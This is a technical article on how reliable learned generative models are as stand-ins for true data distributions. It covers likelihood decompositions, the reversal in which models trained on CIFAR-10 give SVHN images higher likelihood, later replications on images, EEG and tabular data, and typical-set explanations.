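# Learned generative models as stand-ins for true distributions in theory-testing experiments

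## What it means to measure a model in place of the world

Some scientific theories describe the probability distribution that real data come from. A theory about images of handwritten digits might predict how much information the top half of a digit shares with the bottom half. Experimenters have only a finite set of images drawn from that distribution, so they test the prediction by training a generative model on the images and measuring the model.

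A generative model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from examples and can usually produce new examples. The *source distribution* is the unknown distribution behind the real data, and a *stand-in* is a generative model that an experiment treats as if it were the source distribution. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on one family of image generators, states that a model can serve as a proxy for drawing samples and evaluating probabilities when it closely approximates the source distribution. How close the approximation has to be, and in what sense, depends on what the experimenter uses the model to measure.

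### The basic quantities

Suppose a model of a bent coin gives heads a probability of 0.9. The **likelihood** of an observation is the probability the model assigns to it. Heads has a likelihood of 0.9, tails 0.1, and the sequence heads, heads, tails 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Such products shrink quickly as sequences get longer, so people work with logarithms. **Bits per dimension** is −(1/D) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the likelihood of the input x and D is the number of values in x. For the three flips, log₂ 0.081 is −3.63, which gives 3.63/3 = 1.21 bits per dimension. A lower value means the input is more probable under the model.

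A **density** describes how probability is spread over continuous data. If a coin rolled along a ruler is equally likely to stop anywhere in a half-metre stretch, its density p(x) there is 2 per metre. The probability that it stops between two points is the integral ∫ p(x) dx from one to the other, or 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for any ten centimetres of the stretch. A density can exceed 1 and changes with the units (the same coin has a density of 0.02 per centimetre), so its value at a single point is not a probability, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* For continuous data, "likelihood" means this value. The *learned density* is the density, or for discrete data the probability, that a trained model assigns to an input.

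**Entropy** is the average negative log-probability of a distribution's own samples, H(q) = −Σ q(x) log₂ q(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and the bent coin has 0.47 bits. For a density, an integral replaces the sum, and the entropy can be negative. The rolling coin, measured in metres, has an entropy of −1 bit.

The **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence**, KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x)/p(x)], is the average extra log-loss from describing samples of q with p instead of q itself. Describing flips of the fair coin with the bent-coin model takes 0.74 extra bits per flip, while describing flips of the bent coin with the fair-coin model takes 0.53. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree.

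**Mutual information** is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). If a second coin matches a fair first coin nine times in ten, the pair has a joint entropy of 1.47 bits and a mutual information of 2 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits. **Total correlation** extends this to any number of variables, TC = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ). If two fair coins are tossed and a third is set to heads exactly when they match, the separate entropies sum to 3 bits and the joint entropy is 2 bits. The total correlation is therefore 1 bit, even though any two of the coins have zero mutual information.

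Digital images complicate this scheme because their pixels are integers from 0 to 255, while many models define densities. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that a density can concentrate on the integer values and reach arbitrarily high likelihoods, even on test data. The usual remedy is to add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. The average log-density of the noisy pixels is then a lower bound on the average log-probability that a matching discrete model gives the original pixels. The negative of that log-probability is the number of bits needed to compress an image without loss. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) reports 2.99 bits per dimension on ImageNet photographs at 64 × 64 pixels. Each photograph has 12,288 colour values, so it would take about 36,700 bits, compared with 98,304 in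 raw form.

### What an average log-likelihood contains

Let p be the model and q the distribution of whatever data the experimenter feeds it. Since log p(x) = log q(x) − log [q(x)/p(x)], averaging over data from q gives

E_q[log p(x)] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p).

The average log-likelihood of data from q under model p equals minus the entropy of q minus the KL divergence from q to p. For example, fair flips under the bent-coin model average ½ log₂ 0.9 + ½ log₂ 0.1 = −1.74 bits, which matches an entropy of 1 bit and a KL divergence of 0.74 bits.

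When q is the source distribution, its entropy does not depend on the model. Raising the average log-likelihood is therefore equivalent to lowering the KL divergence from source to model, which is the standard justification for training by maximum likelihood.

The equation also holds for data from a different source than the training data. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) applies it to such data, called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Entropy is no longer a constant in this comparison, since it can differ between the two sources. Under a perfect model of the bent coin, the coin's own flips have an average log-likelihood of −0.47 bits. A two-headed coin has zero entropy and a divergence of 0.15 bits from the model, so its flips have a higher average, −0.15 bits. Image models show this kind of reversal too. For example, a model of animals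 and vehicles can give higher likelihood to house numbers than to its own kind of data, but the coin example alone doesn't show that the cause is the same.

The identity requires both distributions to have densities of the same type on the same space, and the divergence is infinite if q produces inputs where p is zero. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that the decomposition does not directly apply to models whose outputs all lie on a lower-dimensional surface inside the space of possible images.

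### How the main model families learn a density

Training replaces the average over the source distribution with an average over the training examples, which creates a further gap between the model and the source. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, warn that a flexible enough model trained without constraints would converge on the training set, assigning all its probability to those examples and none to anything new. Practitioners constrain the model or stop training early, and evaluate it on *held-out data*, which come from the same source but were not used in training.

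**Autoregressive models** write the probability of an input as a product of conditional probabilities, p(x) = p(x₁) p(x₂|x₁) ⋯ p(x_D|x₁, …, x_{D−1}). A network predicts each value from the ones before it, and training raises the log-probability of the value that came next in the data. Each conditional distribution sums to one, so their product does too, and the likelihood is exact. In visual autoregressive models, as *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) describes them, a separate network first turns the image into a short code of discrete tokens, so the model gives an exact likelihood for the code but not for the pixels.

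**Normalizing flows** learn an invertible function f that maps data to a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The density follows from the change-of-variables formula, log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|, where p_Z is the density of the simple distribution and the last term accounts for how much f stretches or shrinks space around x. Flows also train by maximum likelihood and give exact likelihoods, but every layer must be invertible and have a Jacobian determinant that is fast to compute, which limits the architecture.

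Variational autoencoders assume that a hidden code z produces each input, so p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz. Because this integral is intractable, training uses a second network, the encoder, which outputs a distribution e(z|x) over codes for x. Training maximises a lower bound on log p(x), given by the average of log p(x|z) over codes drawn from e(z|x), minus KL(e(z|x)‖p(z)). The gap between log p(x) and the bound equals KL(e(z|x)‖p(z|x)), the divergence of the encoder's distribution from the model's correct distribution over codes. A low bound can therefore mean that the model fits the data poorly or that the encoder is poor.

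**Diffusion models** are trained on data with Gaussian noise added at many strengths. The network learns to predict the noise by minimising squared error, which amounts to learning the *score*, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. Sampling starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The training loss corresponds to a bound on the likelihood. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) provides a second way to estimate likelihood. It pairs the random denoising process with a deterministic differential equation that passes through the same distributions if the scores are correct. Adding up the change in log-density along the equation's path gives a likelihood for any input. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images of animals and vehicles, this method gave 3.28 bits per dimension for an existing diffusion model with bounds of 3.70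 to 3.75. The figures are not quite comparable, because the bounds are for integer pixels and the newer figure is for pixels with added noise.

That paper calls the result exact, but *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) describes the link between diffusion models and likelihoods as typically only approximate, because the learned scores and the numerical solution are both approximate. Computing the change in log-density also takes a lot of computation for images, so implementations commonly use a random estimate instead, Hutchinson's estimator. It is unbiased, but *Efficiently Access Diffusion Fisher* (2025) notes that it may be inaccurate for individual samples. It is therefore safer to use for an average over thousands of images than for a claim about one of them.

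A density computed from a diffusion model may not describe the distribution that produced its samples. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) explains that the density at a given point can be evaluated exactly for the deterministic sampler but not for the random one. When the learned scores are imperfect, the two samplers have different distributions, so an experimenter who samples with one and computes densities with the other is measuring two different stand-ins. The same paper discusses a type of diffusion model that had the best sample quality of its time, but whose deterministic version scored about 3.45 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, worse than the roughly 3.13 of a comparable type.

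*Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) notes that flow maps, a newer framework, speed up sampling by using only a few steps, but evaluating likelihoods still takes a lot of computation. Generative adversarial networks, which are trained to produce samples that a classifier can't distinguish from real data, provide no tractable density.

### Three ways of reading a stand-in

Researchers can compute a number from a model even when the training data do not determine that number. Experiments use models as stand-ins in three ways, and training constrains the results much more in some than in others.

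Training most directly supports averaging the learned log density over real data, because maximum likelihood maximizes this average. Held-out data provide a check on it. Apart from sampling noise, the average negative log-likelihood equals the source's entropy plus the model's divergence from the source. Since the divergence cannot be negative, the result can only overestimate the entropy, but it doesn't show by how much. A result of 2.99 bits per dimension could come from a nearly perfect model of very unpredictable data or a mediocre model of more regular data. Comparing two models on the same data helps a little, because the entropy cancels. In the CIFAR-10 results that accompany the differential-equation method, a flow called Glow scores 3.35 bits per dimension and the best diffusion model scores 2.99. With 3,072 values per image, Glow's divergence from the source must be at least about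 1,100 bits per image. The comparison doesn't show how large the diffusion model's divergence is.

Experiments that draw samples from the model depend instead on where it places its probability. Maximum likelihood penalizes a model heavily for giving real data too little probability, but only lightly for placing probability elsewhere. Theis and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an excellent model is mixed with white noise, so that 99% of the samples are noise. The likelihood of any real image falls by a factor of at most 100, which is 4.61 nats, or 6.64 bits. Spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 0.002 bits per dimension. Published flows with scores of 3.28 and 3.29 bits per dimension differ by roughly 30 bits per image, several times the loss from adding the noise.

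Such a mixture shows that a good likelihood does not guarantee good samples, although no one trains one on purpose and anyone who looked at its samples would notice the problem. Convincing samples don't guarantee a good likelihood either. A lookup table of training images with imperceptible noise added produces convincing samples but has a terrible likelihood on new data. An experiment that relies on samples therefore needs a check on the samples themselves, preferably on the statistics that the theory concerns. Such a check is at least possible, because real images are available for comparison.

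**Evaluating the density at inputs that came from neither the source nor the model** has the weakest support. These inputs are images that have been edited, partly redrawn or optimised to score highly, and images from another dataset. The training objective contains the density only at training examples. Elsewhere, the data constrain the model only because total probability must equal one, which limits how much probability is left over but not where it goes. The architecture and the course of training determine where it goes. Kim and Yoon (2026) write in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* that training cannot directly control KL(q‖p) for a foreign dataset q, because q is unavailable during training.

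A model can pass tests of its held-out likelihood and its samples and still be badly wrong about a particular input. Suppose the true source is 100 fair coin flips, so that every sequence has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the stand-in matches it perfectly except that it moves one millionth of its probability onto the sequence of 100 heads. The average log-likelihood of real data drops by about 0.0000014 bits per sequence, which is too little for a held-out test to detect, and a million samples from the stand-in would contain the all-heads sequence about once. Yet the stand-in assigns that sequence about 2⁸⁰ times the probability of any other, so a search for the most probable input would return it.

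Conditional probabilities belong partly in the same category. One proposed experiment on digits would redraw pixels one at a time, each from its distribution given all the others, to see what information survives. With a learned density over integer pixels, that distribution is p(x) divided by the sum of p over all 256 versions of the image in which only this pixel changes. The source would rarely or never produce most of those versions. The noise mixture of Theis and colleagues offers some reassurance when the experiment starts from a real image. Mixing in noise hardly changes the predictions for missing pixels, because the good component accounts for the surrounding real pixels so much better than the noise does. That reassurance weakens as redrawn pixels replace the real ones.

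## Comparisons of likelihood across datasets

To test how a learned density behaves away from its training data, a researcher can train a model on one dataset, then compare its likelihood on held-out data from the same source with its likelihood on a second dataset whose inputs have the same size. Many people expected the second dataset to score lower. Bishop suggested in 1994 that a system could use a density model in this way to protect a classifier, by refusing to make a prediction for any input of low enough density, and researchers were still recommending the idea in 2017.

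### The 2018 experiments

Nalisnick and colleagues ran the comparison on Glow, a flow model, using a version small enough to fit on one graphics processor. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs of house numbers. They trained another on FashionMNIST, which contains 28 × 28 greyscale images of clothing, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table gives the average bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihood.

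| Images evaluated | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Held-out images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| The other dataset (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| A constant image (mid-grey or black) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

Under a model trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN house numbers take 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than held-out CIFAR-10 images. Over 3,072 colour values, the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, so a typical house number has a density around 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. The gap for MNIST is about 880 bits. Overfitting is a poor explanation, because training and held-out images differ by less than 0.08 bits per dimension. Histograms of the likelihoods show that the whole SVHN distribution lies higher, so a few extreme images don't explain the gap.

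Constant images have the highest likelihood, as earlier work on generative models had noted. Images of random pixels have the lowest. The CIFAR-10 model would need almost 16 bits to encode each of their values, although storing the raw values takes only 8 bits each.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with other datasets. Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, gave SVHN a higher likelihood than faces. When they trained it on ImageNet photographs, SVHN scored far higher than held-out ImageNet images, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 scored modestly higher. The reversal also appeared in a variational autoencoder, a second flow model and the autoregressive model PixelCNN. Their PixelCNN outputs a probability for each possible pixel value, so the effect isn't specific to continuous densities.

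Swapping the datasets removes the effect. Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, and Glow trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST. Someone who ran the experiment only in this direction would conclude that density identifies unfamiliar images very well.

Stopping training early would not have removed the gap, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five independently trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. In the change-of-variables formula, SVHN images score slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on the Gaussian term, and their higher likelihood comes from the volume term, log |det ∂f/∂x|. This suggested that the volume term caused the gap. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore trained a constant-volume version of Glow, in which this term is the same for every input, but SVHN still had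 the higher likelihood.

They then offered a partial explanation for the constant-volume version. Let s be the source distribution, q the distribution of the second dataset, and Σ_s and Σ_q their covariance matrices. If both datasets have the same mean x₀, a second-order expansion of the log-density around x₀ gives

E_q[log p(x)] − E_s[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_s)].

In a constant-volume Glow, the curvature term is negative for all parameter values, so the dataset with the smaller pixel variance should have the higher average likelihood. SVHN has the smaller variance in all three colour channels (49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, summed over pixel positions). The prediction does not depend on which dataset the model was trained on, which fits the result of the swap. It also implies that reducing an image's contrast should raise its likelihood, and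 moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised likelihoods for both datasets. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion is crude. It treats the log-density as quadratic over the whole range of real images, and the derivation does not cover the ordinary Glow that produced the table.

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) independently found the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result while improving anomaly detectors by training them on examples of outliers. PixelCNN++, then among the best density models, could give SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images after training on CIFAR-10. They reduced the problem by adding a ranking loss, which penalises the model unless it gives a training image a log-probability some margin above an outlier's. The outliers for their CIFAR-10 experiments came from a large collection of small web images.

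This may be a good trade-off for building a detector, but it is less attractive when the model has to serve as a stand-in for the true distribution. The model no longer maximises the likelihood of the data alone, so its density away from the data depends partly on which outliers the experimenter chose.

### Searches for the most probable inputs

A comparison between datasets can only test inputs that somebody has already collected. Another approach is to search for the inputs to which a model gives the highest density. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, did this for diffusion models. They start by running an ordinary sampler part of the way, which leaves a noisy image. The ordinary sampler would continue with denoising steps that include some randomness. Their high-density sampler drops the random part and follows

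dy = [f(t) y − g²(t) ∇log p_t(y)] dt

down to zero noise, where f and g come from the noise schedule and ∇log p_t is the score. If the data were Gaussian, this path would end exactly at the most probable clean image given the noisy one. For real images it is an approximation, so even more probable images may exist. The results nevertheless almost always have a higher likelihood than ordinary samples.

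The images' appearance depends on how much noise remains when the random steps stop. With a lot of noise left, the search tends to return blank images. A moderate amount gives something like a cartoon drawing, even though the training data contained no cartoons, and a small amount gives a blurry picture. Karczewski and colleagues report that an ordinary sampler never returns images of such high likelihood in practice. On a dataset of face photographs, they also found a 97% correlation between the model's likelihood estimates and the amount of information in an image, measured by its size as a compressed PNG file.

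An older result on machine translation is more extreme. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) developed an exact search for a translation model's most probable output. On a standard English–German test set, that output was empty for more than half of the sentences. Practical systems had avoided this because their beam search, which keeps only a limited number of partial translations, usually missed the most probable output.

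Translations are discrete, so their scores are probabilities rather than densities and don't depend on the choice of units. The top-ranked output can still be rare. A long sentence has many acceptable translations, which share the probability, but only one empty translation. If the empty translation had a probability of one in a thousand and no full translation had a probability above one in two thousand, the empty one would rank first.

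### Newer models and other kinds of data

Models have become much better at predicting held-out images since 2018. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) reports 2.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.35 for the full-size Glow. The improvement is about 3,000 bits per image, nearly as large as the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the original experiment, and could plausibly have eliminated the reversal.

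Recent papers usually report the comparison as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For raw likelihood, this is the probability that a randomly chosen held-out input has a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen input from the other dataset. A value of 1 means the held-out data always score higher, 0.5 means no separation, and anything below 0.5 is a reversal. Li and colleagues list values from earlier work of 0.24 for Glow and 0.32 for PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Their own model reaches 0.74, but with a two-sided test that flags unusually high or unusually low likelihoods. A model can do well on this test while assigning higher likelihoods to SVHN images, so the result does not show whether their model avoids the reversal.

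In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) report raw likelihoods. They used flow matching to train continuous normalizing flows, which transform noise into images by following a differential equation. They trained a separate model on each of three datasets and reduced the CelebA faces to 32 × 32 pixels.

| Trained on | Compared with | AUROC of raw likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 |
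| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 |

The original result therefore still appears in a 2026 model. An image of a house number has a higher likelihood than a held-out CIFAR-10 image in about 90% of pairs, and the asymmetry remains. Of the six image comparisons, two show the reversal, one shows no separation, and three come out as people originally expected.

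Image preparation can change such numbers greatly. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier diffusion-based detector whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller images and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging blurs images, and the detector may have been detecting the blur. It did not use raw likelihood, but the same concern applies to any comparison between datasets with different original resolutions.

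Corrupting the held-out images avoids this problem because the subject matter stays the same. With the CIFAR-10 model, Gaussian blur gave an AUROC of 0.20 and reduced contrast gave 0.19, so these degraded images usually had a higher likelihood than clean ones. Gaussian noise gave 1.00. The average over all 19 corruptions was 0.59, which could be mistaken for weak but correct detection, even though some corruptions raised the likelihood and others lowered it.

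The same thing happens with brain recordings. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained flow-matching models on two-second segments of 19-electrode electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. They altered held-out segments in ways that could happen by accident, such as applying the wrong filter, and compared the likelihoods of the altered and original segments.

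A filter that removed everything above 15 Hz gave an AUROC of 0.016 on one clinical dataset and 0.007 on another. On the first dataset, a filtered segment had a higher likelihood than a genuine one in more than 98% of pairs. Raising the cutoff weakened the effect, with an AUROC of 0.246 at 30 Hz and 0.461 at 45 Hz. Resampling the signal to give the model a smoother input also raised the signal's likelihood. By contrast, measuring the voltages against a different reference electrode gave AUROCs above 0.9, and shuffling all the channels gave 0.823 on the first dataset. Among the unaltered recordings, completely flat segments had the highest likelihood, much like the constant images in the 2018 experiments.

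Bomatter and Gouk also varied the amount of training data, starting from 25 participants. For the resampled recordings, raw likelihood became a worse detector as the training set grew. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to have caused the reversal, at least over the range they tested. Other kinds of estimation error remain possible, since more data may not correct a bias that comes from the network's architecture.

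### Tabular data, where the reversal is rare

Results are quite different for ordinary tables of measurements. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a simple normalizing flow on all 47 tabular datasets in the ADBench benchmark. They trained it on half of the normal records in each dataset, then compared the likelihoods of the remaining normal records with those of the anomalies. The AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast (0.465), and below 0.6 on five. The flow's average AUROC was 0.858, higher than that of any of the 13 other detectors.

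Kim and colleagues also propose a formal criterion for a "counterintuitive" failure, which requires that most rival detectors outperform the likelihood and that the smallest of their leads exceed a threshold. No tabular dataset met the criterion at the thresholds they first tried (0.3 to 0.6), partly because the criterion is strict. On yeast, seven of the 13 rivals did better than the flow, but one led by only 0.0002. The largest lead any rival had on any tabular dataset was 0.166, so using the average or largest lead would not have changed this result.

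The count of AUROCs below 0.5 is more useful than this criterion for assessing a stand-in, because a density that ranks anomalies above normal data has the same defect whether or not other detectors also perform poorly. However, the count may be too low, because Kim and colleagues chose the flow's settings to maximise its average AUROC across the benchmark, using labelled anomalies that an experimenter would not normally have.

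Their first explanation is the difference in dimension. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. As with the two-headed coin, even a perfect model of the source gives the second dataset a higher average likelihood if that dataset's entropy is lower than the source's by more than its KL divergence from the source. If each added dimension contributes a similar amount to the gap between the two averages, the gap grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Under some further assumptions, the random variation between inputs grows more slowly, so the two sets of likelihoods overlap less as dimension increases.

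To test this, Kim and colleagues used independent component analysis to reduce images to a smaller number of roughly independent values, then trained a flow on those values. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and SVHN as the comparison, going from 1,024 components to 30 raised the AUROC from 0.084 to 0.349. It rose from 0.121 to 0.471 with CelebA as the training data, and from 0.231 to 0.314 with CIFAR-10. Lower dimension weakened the reversal, but the AUROC stayed below 0.5 in all three cases. Many tabular datasets have about 30 features and show no reversal, so dimension can't be the whole explanation.

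The second explanation is correlation between features. Neighbouring pixels are strongly related, so real images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Kim and colleagues estimate an intrinsic dimension of about 11 for CIFAR-10, or 0.4% of the 3,072 values in each image. For four of the tables, the ratio ranges from 39% to 81%. Of the 28 tables on which the flow did not rank first or second, 82% had a ratio below 50%. That figure would be more informative alongside the same figure for the other 19 tables.

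The type of anomaly may matter as well. By the paper's formula, a perfect model can reverse the ranking only if the anomalies have lower entropy than the normal data. Anomalies in a table may often be more scattered than normal records, and a perfect model would then rank them lower on average at any dimension. A tabular benchmark may therefore contain few cases like CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where the normal data is varied and the anomalies are much simpler.

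The choice of representation also matters. ADBench includes ten datasets of embeddings, which are the lists of features a pretrained network produces from images or text. The flow had a higher AUROC than every rival neural network on nine of the ten datasets. Its AUROC was 0.953 on CIFAR-10 embeddings, but only 0.584 on SVHN embeddings and 0.501 on film review embeddings. An experimenter who finds no reversal in an embedding learns little about a density over the original pixels.

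### High density without samples

The original Glow results show why the reversal does not mean that a model trained on CIFAR-10 produces images of house numbers. Glow trained on SVHN encodes held-out SVHN images at 2.057 bits per dimension, which sets an upper limit on their entropy. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 encodes them at 2.389 bits per dimension. The KL divergence from SVHN to the CIFAR-10 model must therefore be at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image.

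If one in a million of the CIFAR-10 model's samples were a faithful draw from the SVHN source, the model's density at any house number would be at least a millionth of the SVHN density, and the divergence would be at most 20 bits. A divergence of 1,020 bits means that at most a fraction 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ of the model's samples are such draws. This bound applies to faithful reproductions of SVHN as a whole, so the model could still occasionally produce an image that resembles a digit. Individual house numbers have a high density, but they occupy such a tiny part of the space of images that their total probability is negligible. Explanations based on typical sets start from this observation.

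A learned density therefore does not rank inputs by whether they belong to the training source. If an experimenter edits an image and its likelihood goes up, the edit may have made the image more realistic or just blurrier.

The comparisons can't establish whether the source density would rank the images differently. If the two Glow models miss their own sources by similar amounts, CIFAR-10 images have about 1.4 bits per dimension more entropy than SVHN images, or about 4,300 bits per image. A perfect model of the CIFAR-10 source would then give house numbers a lower average likelihood than CIFAR-10 images only if the house numbers' divergence from that source exceeded 4,300 bits. If the source can never produce anything like a house number, the divergence is infinite and the reversal is due to estimation error. If the source gives house numbers a density that is small but high enough to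 keep the divergence below 4,300 bits, a perfect model would show the reversal too. More held-out CIFAR-10 images would do little to settle this, because they provide almost no evidence about the source density at a house number.

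## Mathematical arguments about why the ranking reverses

Some researchers think that even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 could give images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, because in high dimensions a region can have high density but contain very little probability. Others think the source density is zero at images of house numbers and the models are wrong there. Bomatter and colleagues still list both views in 2026.

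### Typical sets

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, illustrated the gap between density and probability with a Gaussian in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. The same calculation works in 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. The log-density of a standard Gaussian in d dimensions is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ½‖x‖².

Only the last term, −‖x‖²/2, varies with x. For a random sample, ‖x‖² is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so the last term averages −1,536 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). At the origin it is zero, so the log-density there is 1,536 nats above the average for samples. The samples' log-densities have a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so the origin is about 39 standard deviations above the average.

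Yet samples never come close to the origin. Their distance from it averages about 55.4, with a standard deviation of 0.7. They lie that far out because the volume of a thin shell grows with the 3,071st power of its radius, which more than makes up for the lower density there.

Information theorists call the region where samples fall the **typical set**. For a tolerance ε, a batch of N inputs is typical if

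|−(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) − H(p)| ≤ ε.

As N grows, the probability that a batch drawn from p meets this condition approaches 1. When N = 1 and p is the standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the condition becomes ½|d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, which describes a thin shell around radius √d.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjectured that image models have a similar geometry. For example, their FashionMNIST model assigned very high density to an all-black image, but they never saw it generate one. House numbers could likewise have high density under a CIFAR-10 model but lie outside its typical set. They therefore proposed a test that flags both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods.

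Duarte and colleagues connect the explanation to directions in which the data vary little. In a Gaussian with unequal variances, each direction lowers a sample's log-density by half a nat on average, however small its variance. If fine detail accounts for thousands of low-variance directions, a smooth image gains up to half a nat in each of them. It can then be quite unusual in a few other directions and still have a higher density than a typical sample. This would fit Karczewski and colleagues' finding that the highest-density images are blurry.

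The Gaussian example is not enough to justify applying the argument to images. The guarantee about typical batches holds for many independent draws, but a detector is usually given one image. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) treat a single image as a long sequence because its log-density is a sum of one term per dimension. In a standard Gaussian these terms are independent, so their total varies little. But pixels in a photograph depend on one another, so the total may vary much more.

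*Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) reports the log-probabilities that a model assigns to 50,000 ImageNet test images. Most follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, but greyscale photographs form a second peak at higher probability. These photographs are real ImageNet images, so an unusually high likelihood does not by itself mean that an image comes from outside the dataset.

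Choi and colleagues looked for the shell directly. Glow maps images to a Gaussian, so CIFAR-10 images should land near radius 55.4 if the model fits them. But images from CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA landed on shells with mean radii between 42 and 54. Even a mean radius of 54 is about two standard deviations below the radius expected for a single Gaussian sample. Glow had not matched the distribution of the kind of data it was trained on, so it had at least some estimation error.

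Choi and colleagues also took SVHN's higher likelihood to mean that its images lie nearer the Gaussian's centre. But in 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues measured a slightly lower Gaussian term for SVHN, which means its images lie slightly further out. The shell in Glow's internal Gaussian therefore can't explain that reversal. A typical-set explanation has to concern the density over pixels, where nobody can write down the typical set.

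New detectors still use the typical set. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) defines an out-of-distribution input as one outside this set, and scores inputs by the ratio of ‖∇log p‖² to −Tr ∇²log p. For a standard Gaussian this ratio is ‖x‖²/d, so it is close to 1 on the shell and 0 at the origin. On other data, Barkley and colleagues found that the raw ratio was not comparable across datasets and models, so they had to compare it with values from known in-distribution data rather than with 1.

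### Entropy and divergence

A whole dataset, like the origin, can have a higher log-density under a model than the model's own samples do. Suppose the model is the standard Gaussian p and the dataset comes from q, a Gaussian with the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.5. Samples of q lie near radius 27.7. Their average value of ½‖x‖² is 384, compared with 1,536 for samples of p, so their average log-density under p is 1,152 nats higher.

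The identity of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem splits this gain into two parts. Since p is a perfect model of its own source, its divergence from that source is zero, and

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p[log p(x)] = H(p) − H(q) − KL(q‖p) = 2,129 − 977 = 1,152 nats.

The narrow Gaussian has 2,129 nats less entropy than the model p, because halving the width in 3,072 directions reduces the entropy by 3,072 × log 2. Lower entropy raises the average log-likelihood that p assigns to its samples, but its KL divergence from p offsets 977 nats of that gain. The same divergence limits how often p produces such inputs, since the chance that a sample of p lands within radius 27.7 is at most e⁻⁹⁷⁷.

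When the model is of the narrow Gaussian instead, the ranking is as expected. The model gives samples from the wide Gaussian an average log-likelihood 4,608 nats lower than it gives its own samples. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiments have the same asymmetry.

A difference in averages could come from a few extreme inputs, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also bound the share of pairs in which the sample from the second dataset has the higher log-likelihood. If μ is the gap between the averages and σ² is the sum of the log-likelihood's variances on the two datasets, this share is at least 1 − σ²/μ² by Chebyshev's inequality. In the Gaussian example, σ² is 1,632, so a sample of q has a higher log-likelihood than a sample of p in at least 99.87% of pairs.

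The identity holds for every model, including inaccurate ones, which limits what the asymmetry can tell us. Let s be the source. Since KL(q‖p) cannot be negative, q can outscore held-out data on average only if

H(q) < H(s) + KL(s‖p).

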